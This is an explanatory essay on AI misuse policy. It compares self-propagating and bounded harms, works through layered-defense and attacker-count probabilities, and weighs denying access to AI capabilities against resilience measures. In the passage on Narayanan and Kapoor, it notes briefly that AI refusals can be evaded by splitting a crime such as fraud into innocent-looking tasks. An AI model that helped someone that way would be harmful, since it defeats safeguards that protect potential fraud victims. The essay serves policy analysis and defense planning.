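# Self-Propagating and Bounded Harms: When to Deny Access to AI Capabilities and When to Rely on Mitigation

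## Spreading harms, bounded harms and the choice between prevention and mitigation

AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI systems to cause harm, such as by writing fraudulent messages, breaking into computers, or perhaps helping to build a weapon. Governments and AI companies can keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them, or they can expect some attacks and limit the damage. Many people think the choice should depend on whether the harm can spread from one victim to the next.

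An attacker could release either a poison or a contagious disease in a room of thirty people, and all thirty would breathe it in. A week later, the poison might have killed all of them, but it would take another attack to harm anyone else. The people who caught the disease would have gone home, ridden the bus and gone to work, and they would have infected some of the people they met without the attacker doing anything more.

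The poison causes bounded harm, which reaches only what the attacker directly hits, so more damage requires more attacks. The disease causes self-propagating harm, which can grow from one release without further effort because each victim can pass the cause on to others. Similarly, an intruder who breaks into one company's network has attacked only that company, while a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself between computers, can spread to companies its author has never heard of.

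A bounded harm can still be large. A bomb in a full stadium is bounded, and so is an attack on a power station that blacks out a city, because the homes that lose power do not cause other homes to lose it. Some self-propagating harms, such as the common cold, are usually mild.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) drew an early version of this distinction in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, separating "localized non-spreading impacts" from propagating ones that cause widespread and irreversible damage. They accepted mitigation and ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm, because a miscalculation there does limited damage. For propagating harm, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. But their category of propagating harm combines spread, scale and irreversibility, which don't always occur together. A cold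 spreads around the world and nearly everybody recovers, while a bounded attack can destroy something irreplaceable. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how often the three properties coincide.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1, because each round of infection is larger than the last, and dies out if R stays below 1. *Maths in a minute* (2024), a series in the Cambridge mathematics magazine Plus, illustrates this with an R of 2, where one case leads to two, then four, then eight, and an R of 0.5, where 10,000 cases lead to 5,000 and then 2,500.

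A poison has an R of zero. A disease with an R of 0.5 is contagious, but it eventually dies out, so its effect is similar to that of a poison that reaches somewhat more people. The threshold that matters for policy is therefore an R of 1, and being contagious is not enough to put a harm above it.

*Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) warns against treating R as a fixed property of a germ. R depends on how long a victim stays infectious, how likely each contact is to pass the infection on, and how many contacts people have, which varies with how they live. Even for measles, the textbook example of a very contagious disease, a 2017 review cited in the paper found feasible values of R from 3.7 to 203.3, depending on the setting.

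They also separate the basic reproduction number, which assumes that nobody is immune, from the effective one, which describes the population as it is. Vaccination doesn't change the basic number, but it lowers the effective one. Isolating the sick also lowers the effective number. Similarly, a computer worm runs out of machines to infect when enough owners have patched theirs. Whether a harm propagates therefore depends on both the pathogen or worm and the defenses it meets, so defenders can sometimes turn a self-propagating harm into a bounded one.

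Delamater and colleagues stress that R does not indicate whether new cases will appear within a day or after months, or whether the disease is mild or deadly. Assessing speed and severity therefore requires separate evidence.

### Where prevention ends and mitigation begins

Several steps separate an AI system that could help an attacker from a person getting hurt, and somebody can intervene at each. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call these steps the Misuse Chain in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. An actor first needs the capability to do harm, then the misuse causes harm, and then society responds. Their summary of the paper, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, illustrates the chain with pornographic deepfakes, fake images of real people. At the capability stage, a company can stop its image generator from producing sexual imagery. At the harm stage, social media platforms can find the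 images and block their spread. At the response stage, courts can punish the people who made them and victims can get redress.

The capability stage covers more than AI. It also includes export controls on chemicals, because someone with a computer-generated design for a toxin still needs the ingredients.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the chain into more steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it, the use leads to an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider impact. The paper calls measures that change what developers build or who gets it "capability-modifying". Measures that act later in the chain are adaptation, which it divides into avoidance, defense and remedy. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a message tailored to one person to trick them into giving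 away a password or other secrets. The table applies these categories to that example. The compensation scheme in the table comes from *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors.

| Kind of measure | When it takes effect | Example for spear phishing | Prevention or mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Before a harmful capability exists | A company trains its model to refuse harmful requests | Prevention (access denial) |
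| Diffusion | Before attackers get the capability | The company cuts off customers who break its terms | Prevention (access denial) |
| Avoidance | Before anyone launches an attack | Employers keep staff contact details hard to find | Prevention |
| Defense | After launch, before the attack succeeds | Trained staff recognize the message and ignore it | Mitigation (hardening) |
| Remedy | After the attack succeeds | A compensation scheme repays the victims | Mitigation (response) |

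Prevention stops an attack before it starts, while mitigation reduces the damage from an attack that someone has launched. Mitigation consists of hardening and response. Hardening makes targets less vulnerable, as when a company patches its software or a school cleans its indoor air. Response means detecting, containing and recovering from an attack. Hardening is mitigation even though people do it in advance, because it does not stop anyone from launching an attack. If a school installs an air filter and someone later releases a germ, fewer children fall ill.

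Punishment is hard to classify in any such scheme. Anderljung and Hazell accurately place it at the end of their chain, because courts act after a crime, but Bernardi and colleagues are also right to count it as avoidance, because the threat of prison deters crime.

In a self-propagating harm such as a contagious disease, every victim is also a new source, whereas a phishing message leads from use to impact in a single sequence of steps. When a hospital isolates the first patients after a biological attack, it is responding to an attack that has already succeeded, but it is also protecting everyone those patients would have met. Mitigation can therefore prevent more harm when the harm spreads than when it comes from a poison, and delaying it also does more damage.

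Access denial is the part of prevention that concerns AI itself. It includes withholding a model, restricting who may use it, or making it refuse requests. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by GovAI, the research center where Anderljung and Hazell wrote their paper, describes current practices. Developers filter dangerous material out of training data, train finished models to behave safely, monitor use, control access, and test models before release to decide what safeguards they need. Monitoring and access control work only while the developer keeps control of the model, so they don't work for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The benefit of denial is also limited by the uplift it withholds, meaning the increase in what an attacker can do that comes from using AI. Denial achieves little if a textbook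 would help the attacker as much as the model would.

The word "resilience" can cover both prevention and mitigation. It ordinarily means a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, which sounds like mitigation. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts measures that "resist" a shock before it occurs, and its example for biological attacks is screening orders for synthetic DNA. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner lists DNA screening among the measures she would pursue instead of long-term limits on access to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for strict limits on access, yet it also uses DNA screening as a model for what AI companies should do with their own customers.

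Both camps therefore like screening. It stops an attacker before an attack, so it counts as prevention, but it leaves AI models alone and so doesn't deny anyone AI capabilities. A person can oppose restrictions on AI and still favor a good deal of prevention.

### What acting early costs

Choosing prevention requires a special reason because it has drawbacks. Anderljung and Hazell argue that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they expect it to get worse the earlier a measure acts in the chain of events leading to harm.

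The reason is mostly a lack of information. An AI company cannot easily tell whether a question about the best way to hack a certain network comes from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. After a break-in, there is no such doubt. A rule that stops a model from writing about violence also stops it from helping with a crime novel. Bernardi and colleagues give a more serious example, in which removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to bioterrorists but also to students and to scientists who fight disease.

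In computer security, restricting access to AI models also hinders defenders. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models...*, points out that the models attackers use to find software flaws also let defenders find and fix those flaws first, and that defenders far outnumber attackers. Whether restrictions do more harm than good depends on the offense-defense balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. If AI helps defenders more, restrictions that affect both sides equally make everyone less safe.

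Anderljung and Hazell put the tradeoff into a formula with two parts. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio compares how much of the misuse a measure removes with how much of the legitimate use it removes. Multiply them, and a result above 1 means that the measure prevents more harm than it destroys benefit:

(harm from misuse ÷ benefit from use) × (share of harm removed ÷ share of benefit removed)

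Suppose, for illustration, that the legitimate uses of a model are worth ten times the harm from its misuse, so that the value ratio is 0.1. A filter that removes 60 percent of the harm and 10 percent of the benefit scores 0.1 × 6, or 0.6, and society would be better off without it. If engineers refine the filter to remove only 4 percent of the benefit, the score rises to 1.5 and the filter is worth having. Now suppose that one possible misuse could start an epidemic, which raises the expected harm a hundredfold and the value ratio to 10. Even a restriction that cuts good and bad uses by the same percentage then scores 10 and is easily worth having.

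Spread can strengthen the argument for denying access by making the harm so large that the bluntness of denial no longer matters. But anything else that makes the harm large enough has the same effect. Anderljung and Hazell name three conditions that favor restricting capabilities: the harm is great, measures later in the chain work poorly, and a targeted restriction is available. Spread is not one of these conditions, and two of their main examples, nuclear weapons and novel toxins, do not pass from victim to victim. Spread may be a good sign that harm will be great and that later measures will fail, but that link needs evidence.

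### The disputed claim

The disputed claim is that society must deny attackers AI capabilities that would help them cause self-propagating harm, but that where harm is bounded, it can leave those capabilities available and rely on hardening and response. Road safety offers some historical support for the half about bounded harm. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of cars kept rising, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drunk driving. One crash does not set off crashes in other towns, so people could learn from each year's deaths while the toll, though terrible, stayed fairly steady. Supporters of the claim doubt that a spreading harm would leave time to learn this way. Either half of the claim could be wrong even if the other is right. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI from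 terrorists who would hack critical infrastructure as well as from those who would make bioweapons, and they make no exception for attacks whose harm doesn't spread. Toner opposes indefinite denial in both cases.

Four questions decide how much of the claim survives:

- How does spread behave? An R above 1 makes a very large disaster possible, which is some way from making it likely, and defenders may be able to bring R down after a release.
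- How fast is response compared with the spread? A vaccine or a software patch that arrives after most people have caught the disease, or most machines the worm, has missed its chance.
- How severe is the harm, and can society undo it? Firms can restore wiped computers from backups, if they kept any. Nobody can restore the dead.
- Can anyone actually deny access, and for how long? Toner argues that once one developer reaches a given level of capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. If she is right, denial buys time, and its value depends on what defenders do with it.

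## The case for denying access when one attack can spread

The case for denial begins with disasters from which nobody recovers, which Taleb and colleagues call ruin, a term from gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing and perhaps win it back, but if he loses everything he can't bet again, however good the next bet would have been. A species that dies out can't recover either.

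They distinguish between local and propagating harm because of the risk of ruin. They want precaution to override cost-benefit analysis only when an action could ruin society as a whole, and they think small risks of ruin add up in a way that other small risks do not.

### Why small risks of ruin add up

Suppose an action carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin. If taking that chance once seems reasonable, taking it again is just as reasonable, and anyone who keeps taking it will eventually lose everything. The chance of ruin is about 63 percent after 10,000 rounds and above 99 percent after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any real risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

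Repeated risk makes eventual ruin certain only if the risk does not shrink too quickly. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the chance of ruin ever occurring is only about 2 percent. A society that becomes safer fast enough can survive indefinitely, so even temporary denial of access could be very valuable if people use the time to reduce the risk.

Taleb and colleagues also argue from the size of the harm, which they measure by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. A flattened town is rebuilt after some years, so the total is finite. Extinction lasts forever, which makes the total infinite, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so no benefit could outweigh it.

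Spread matters because it links events that would otherwise be separate. One person's heart attack does not cause another's, so 99 percent of a year's heart attacks practically cannot fall on one day. Statisticians say that such harms have thin tails. When each event can set off others, the tails can be fat, meaning that a single event may outweigh all the rest combined. Past events are then a poor guide to future ones. Taleb and colleagues give the example of the 2008 financial crash, which followed decades of calm in which banks had become increasingly dependent on each other.

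Taleb and colleagues recommend precaution only where the tails are fat and the whole system is exposed, and rigorous risk management where the tails are fat but the exposure is local. Their principle mostly doesn't apply to everyday risks such as crossing the road, because one pedestrian's fatal mistake does not spread to others.

They were writing about the side effects of technologies such as crops and power stations, and barely mentioned terrorists. Their argument also applies to AI misuse if the risky action is releasing a model. The developer then takes a risk on everyone's behalf, and Anderljung and Hazell point out that nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, even if severe harm follows.

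### When one success is enough

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). The hypothesis is that the urn also contains a black ball, a technology that will almost certainly devastate civilization unless states become far better at policing and at cooperating with each other. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

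Bostrom illustrates the added danger of spread by comparing two weapons that a team of five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If it were a germ that could kill billions from a single release, he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed.

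He assumes that some team would try because, among billions of people, a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

But Bostrom's reasoning also covers some bounded weapons. If an ordinary person could easily make a bomb that destroys a city, he thinks hundreds of people would each destroy at least one, and civilization would fall even though nothing spread from city to city. A catastrophe requires fewer successful attackers when an attack can spread, possibly only one, but a bounded weapon can also cause a catastrophe if it is easy enough to make.

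In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making small groups more destructive. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or any similar harm. His objection is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that the damage is already rising, but it is less reassuring about a weapon that would have to work only once.

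### Applying the idea to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could put such a weapon within reach of more people. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, but the harm was bounded. The Black Death, a natural pandemic, killed roughly half of Europe's population. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could give a group like Aum the expertise to cause something closer to the Black Death. They report that some AI systems without safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests.

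They expect defenders to be too slow. Scientists need time to develop a treatment for a new disease, and the disease keeps spreading while they work. Many viruses still have no cure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same argument in a passage quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, by one of his critics. Germs "spread rapidly on their own", he writes, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people very quickly.

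Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it helps attackers more and could also cause a catastrophe. The second condition is needed because many tools favor wrongdoers without endangering a country. Self-replication can satisfy both conditions by increasing the harm and delaying the defense.

They also apply the rule to attacks on power grids and water systems, whose operators are often slow to fix known flaws. They point to the failed American effort to build a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also wants broad coverage, with the government able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, or automated research that speeds up the other three.

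The evidence that attackers have the advantage is weaker than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. The report also says that many questions remain open about how to shift the balance toward safety.

Anderljung and Hazell start from the opposite presumption. They would rather deal with misuse late in the chain, as the police mostly do with crime. They make an exception when some or all of their three conditions for restricting capabilities hold:

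- **The harm is large.** It may outweigh the benefits of the capability, or be so severe in absolute terms that it justifies spending heavily on a well-designed restriction.
- **Other measures work poorly.** Nuclear weapons are their main example. A warhead destroys a city in very little time, missile defenses may make a confrontation more likely, and threatening to retaliate risks escalation. States therefore try to keep other states from getting the bomb.
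- **A targeted restriction is available.** A company can watch how a user behaves over many requests and limit the access of those who keep asking for suspicious things, while hardly affecting anyone else.

A weapon that starts a deadly epidemic would probably meet the first two conditions. The third depends on whether developers can separate the knowledge an attacker needs from the rest of biology.

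### The argument as premises

Together, these works support an argument with six premises:

1. AI can give many people the ability to launch an attack that only a few experts could launch before.
2. Among that many people, some will try.
3. If the attack spreads, one success can cause a catastrophe.
4. Hardening will leave gaps, and response will be slower than the spread.
5. Society could not recover from the worst outcomes, so it cannot rely on learning from its first failure.
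6. Developers and governments can keep the capability from enough attackers to matter, at a cost smaller than the harm they avert.

Therefore, they should deny attackers access to the capability.

The third premise is usually false for a bounded attack, because the damage from one success doesn't spread beyond that attack, and people can learn from it before the next. The sixth premise is about AI companies and governments and doesn't follow from the mathematics of spread, so someone could accept the first five and still think that denying access is hopeless.

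### Why defenders have to win every time

People who favor denial often say that an attacker has to win only once, while defenders have to win every time. A short calculation shows what this means. Let *p* be the chance that one attacker succeeds in a given year, and *n* the number of attackers. Each attacker fails with probability 1 − *p*. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

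1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose there are 1,000 capable attackers, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success per year. Any particular attacker will almost certainly fail, but the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. That leaves a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds within the year.

These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. If denying access reduced the number of attackers from 1,000 to 100, the yearly chance that somebody succeeds would fall to about 10 percent. Anderljung and Hazell favor some restrictions even if a determined person could get around them, because fewer people would remain capable of doing harm. But the yearly chance would also fall to about 10 percent if there were still 1,000 attackers and better defenses cut each one's chance of success to 0.01 percent, so the formula gives no reason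 to prefer denial over hardening. In either case, if nothing else improves, the chance that somebody succeeds within ten years is back at 63 percent.

The formula works just as well for a poison. With the original numbers, an average of one attack a year succeeds, whether or not the harm spreads. One mass poisoning a year would be terrible, but a country could survive it, whereas it might not survive one engineered pandemic a year.

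Independence is a strong assumption. If all 1,000 attackers followed the same flawed plan from the same AI model, they might all fail together, and the chance that anyone succeeded could be as low as 0.1 percent.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the idea of many potential attackers to the survival of whole civilizations. His model has one parameter for how lethal a civilization's biotechnology is, informed by data from the medical research database PubMed, and another for its psychology and society. Even with optimistic values for the second parameter, the model gives human civilization a median survival time of decades to centuries. There is no record comparable to PubMed of how often people who could end civilization choose to do it, so the result is best read as a warning that depends on the model's assumptions.

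### Attackers have to get through every layer

A successful attack usually takes several steps, such as stealing a password, getting past a firewall, avoiding an alarm and reaching the part of the network that matters. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models what would happen if AI let attackers make enormous numbers of attempts against defenses like these. Worms already make many attempts, but AI could make each one different, whereas a worm's are so alike that a target that stops one will typically stop them all.

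In Lohn's basic model, an attempt succeeds only if every layer of defense fails. Let *f* be the chance that one layer fails and *k* the number of layers. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets through all of them with probability *f*ᵏ. That replaces *p* in the earlier formula, so the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *f*ᵏ)ⁿ

If each layer stops 90 percent of attempts, three layers let through one in 1,000, the same 0.1 percent as in the earlier example. The table shows the effect of adding layers when each attacker tries once.

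| Layers, each stopping 90% | Chance of a breach with 1,000 attackers | Chance of a breach with 1,000,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 9 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Three more layers are therefore enough to offset a thousandfold increase in attackers. The layers also don't need to be very good. In one of Lohn's examples, five attackers facing ten defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time have a combined chance of success of only about 0.1 percent.

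Lohn also considers defenders who expect an intruder to get through every layer eventually and use the delay to find them. If AI speeds up both sides equally, a single attack is no more likely to succeed, although attackers can try more often. It matters much more if AI speeds up one side more than the other.

His most dangerous attackers learn from their failures and never have to beat the same defense twice. He gives the defenders 15 layers, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and a 5 percent chance of detecting the attacker at each attempt. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that any of them gets through undetected is below 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers reduces that chance to about one in a hundred million.

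These results depend on some generous assumptions, including that attackers do not share what they learn and that defenders, once they catch an attacker, repair everything he has broken. Lohn presents the models as a starting point for debate. The results depend most on the assumption that layers fail independently. If a single flaw opened every layer at once in one attempt in 10,000, perhaps because the same company supplied them all, adding layers could not bring the risk from 1,000 attackers much below 10 percent.

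Supporters of denial can also point out that the model describes a single target, while the world has millions, some of them badly defended. If a company has only two layers of defense that each stop 90 percent of attempts, at least one of 1,000 attackers is almost certain to break in. When the harm is bounded, the damage is limited to that company and whoever depends on it. A worm could spread from that company to others. But every copy would use the same technique, so networks that can stop that technique would stop all the copies.

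Denying access to an AI model is one layer of defense. If refusals stop 90 percent of would-be attackers, they contribute as much as any other layer that stops 90 percent. The calculation is therefore no reason to abandon denial, but it weakens the claim that denial is indispensable. Society could do without it if enough other layers worked independently and were less burdensome. Such layers are easier to imagine for a company network than for a pathogen. Biology has barriers too, including the difficulty of laboratory work, but AI might lower that barrier.

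### Infinite harm and the dispute over modified crops

If we treat ruin as infinitely bad, any chance of it, whether one in two or one in a trillion, gives an infinite expected harm. A wild suspicion of ruin then counts for as much as a well-founded one. Precautions can also carry a tiny risk of ruin. For example, withholding an AI model might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a natural plague. Granting and withholding access would then both have infinite expected harm, with no way to compare them.

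Taleb and colleagues respond by limiting which suspicions count. A risk has to be able to reach the whole system and destroy it beyond recovery. They write that a monster in Loch Ness, even if it existed, would not justify applying their principle, because it could hurt people only at Loch Ness. They believe analysts can tell whether harm could go global by studying how the parts of the system are connected, without calculating probabilities.

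The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) was "generally sympathetic" to Taleb's perspective but didn't agree with everything. The NESS (2014), a skeptics' group, accepted almost zero tolerance for risks to civilization but rejected the idea that any permanent harm should count as infinite.

If precaution is decisive for some threats and out of place for others, sorting them correctly is very important. Taleb and colleagues tried to do this for nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They held that nuclear power, in small quantities, could be judged by ordinary cost-benefit analysis because its dangers are well studied and mostly local. They applied the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops and called for severe limits on them. The crops can breed with wild plants, which makes the change impossible to reverse. They were also widespread by 2014, when they made up almost 90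 percent of American corn and 94 percent of American soybeans. Taleb and colleagues compared the argument that the crops could reduce hunger to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

Trevor Charles, a biologist who reviewed the paper, asked for evidence that genetically modified crops spread uncontrollably. He said that nobody had ever reported harm to human health from the process of genetic modification, and that farmers can plant a single crop over huge areas whether or not it is genetically modified. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) cited a report on escaped genes and studies that they considered evidence of harm. But they compared demands for biological citations to asking a roulette expert about carpentry because somebody had to build the wheel. They maintained that "we do not need evidence of harm", since the purpose of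 precaution is to act before such evidence exists.

Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, complained that the paper ignored biological constraints. In an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs*, the risk consultant David Ropeik called the case for ruin largely speculation and said none of the studies behind it pointed to ruin.

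The critics have the stronger argument. Taleb and colleagues give good reasons to think that modified genes can spread, but a gene can spread without doing much damage, just as a cold can. We cannot tell what a particular gene will do in a new field from how the fields are connected. Taleb and colleagues also say that a good safety record proves little, because surviving a round of Russian roulette does not make the gun safe. This analogy assumes that modified genes carry a risk of severe harm, which is the point in dispute.

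Their sorting was also uneven. In their reply to Charles, they discussed a US National Academy of Sciences ranking of how likely different ways of changing plants are to have unintended effects. Mutation breeding, in which breeders expose plants to chemicals or radiation, was the most likely to have them, but it falls outside their definition of genetic engineering and so outside the limits they proposed. They answered that the other three of the top four methods were forms of genetic engineering, and that the ranking might differ for effects on whole ecosystems.

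Strict limits harm people when the danger of ruin is imaginary. Scientists modified golden rice, one of the disputed crops, to help people who lack vitamin A. Taleb and colleagues thought ordinary vitamin fortification was safer. But if golden rice poses no danger of ruin, strict limits on it take away an option from poor people and protect nobody. Taleb and colleagues also warn that people often mistake local harm for ruin, and they compare the resulting overreaction to dangerous surgery for a benign growth.

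The case for denying access to an AI capability doesn't require treating the harm as infinite. Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion deaths. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 would mean 1.2 million expected deaths a year, enough to justify restrictions that block many beneficial uses, while a chance of one in a billion would mean about one expected death a year and justify hardly any restrictions. People who think extinction is worse than the deaths alone can use a larger number, as long as it is finite. Decision-makers then have to estimate the probability for each capability, including how much it would help an attacker and whether defenders could stop the attack in time. The fact that viruses can spread is not enough to justify restricting everything an AI model can do in virology.

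## The case for resilience even when attacks can spread

Toner accepts most of the case for denying access. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to release a new bioweapon or hack critical infrastructure, that some people would try, that one attack could kill thousands or even millions, and that society can't currently prevent such attacks reliably. But she doesn't think governments must therefore indefinitely keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, a policy she calls nonproliferation, a term from nuclear weapons policy. She thinks a serious attempt would fail and would also damage people's freedom.

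### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

An AI policy can aim at what Toner calls a frontier target, meaning whatever the most advanced models are at the time. Or it can aim at a fixed-capability target, meaning a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid.

The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can monitor the frontier by watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But the cost of reaching any given capability falls as chips and training methods improve. The first company to reach it may spend a fortune, and others can soon do the same for much less. Suppose a model able to help with an attack costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls by three-quarters each year. Five years later, training an equally capable model would cost less than $100,000.

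Terrorists need a model that is good enough, not the best in the world, so preventing misuse means controlling access to a fixed level of capability. Toner imagines a world in which nuclear bombs need less and less uranium over time. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology hasn't developed that way, but an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

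Some people reply that defenders will always have newer, better models than attackers. She thinks this will help in some cases, but not enough to make nonproliferation the right goal. A better model might design a vaccine sooner, but people still have to manufacture and administer it.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Many opponents of restrictions in the open-source community argue that denial won't work but don't say what to do instead. Toner criticizes them for this, because showing that denial won't work doesn't reduce the danger. She proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the limited time between the first model with a dangerous capability and when such models become widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

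For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes DNA screening, stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and drugs that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

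She sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Companies can hold back new capabilities for a while, which she supports, and researchers can spot the danger earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps novices with the steps of making a bioweapon. When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so she thought this buffer had already begun.

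How much a delay helps depends on how long the defense takes to build. Suppose a buffer would last one year, and denying access adds another. A defense that takes six months would have been ready anyway. One that takes 18 months will now be ready in time, which may determine whether an attack succeeds. Refitting all of a country's buildings with better ventilation might take ten years, so it would still be far from finished after two. But a country that has refitted a fifth of its buildings is safer than one that has refitted a tenth.

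Toner doesn't promise that this will work. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and the possibility of losing control of superintelligent AI. Even a single threat could leave too little time to adapt. Somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

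The idea got an early test in computer security in 2026, when Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. An article in Lawfare compared this head start to an adaptation buffer, but warned that AI seemed much better at finding flaws than at producing patches. Developers have to test patches carefully, because a bad one can break the systems it should protect. In October 2026, so many new flaws were disclosed that some people called it Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought the strain on emergency teams looked like "the system working", since more people were now trying to patch the internet. That reading is fair, but it also means that much of the patching was still unfinished when the buffer was running out.

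### The danger of relying on one barrier

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a stronger claim than Toner's, that nonproliferation would make society less safe in the long run. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

Their main worry is that society's safety is brittle if it depends on keeping a model away from attackers. It can fail as soon as somebody leaks the model, gets around its refusals or learns to train an equivalent, and people who trusted the barrier will have neglected other defenses. Refusals are especially unreliable because an attacker can divide a crime such as fraud into innocent-looking tasks, like writing a persuasive email. An email filter or a wary employee can still stop the fraud later.

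Narayanan and Kapoor also think denial could help attacks spread. If only a few companies are allowed to offer powerful models, many products will depend on the same model, and one flaw in it could expose them all. They compare this to the worms of the 2000s that targeted Microsoft Windows, which ran on so many computers. The same problem appears in Lohn's model, where extra layers of defense add little protection if one flaw opens them all.

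In a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe what it would take to enforce denial. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, an international inspection agency and even military confrontation, although bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. As models become cheaper to copy, a government serious about denial would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and might even have to limit where AI researchers can travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of denial how far they would go.

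They call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it acts on expected instead of demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process. The US government showed in 2026 how quickly it could take such a measure. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

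The history of encryption is one reason for their suspicion. US officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide, so the government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed mandatory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own. After courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But this history doesn't show that governments are wrong to restrict other technologies, some of which, unlike encryption, could be used to start an epidemic.

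Kapoor and Narayanan's example of the early internet worms is more relevant, because worms spread. The worms caused billions of dollars in damage, but nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at patching. Kapoor and Narayanan add that anyone could download tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match, and that these mostly became tools for defense. They admit that the transition was painful, when 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline, and that government action to improve security might have reduced the damage.

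This is good evidence against the claim that any harm that spreads requires denying access, but it is weaker evidence about pandemics. People could learn from each worm because they could repair or replace the computers, but learning about pandemics the same way could mean millions of deaths.

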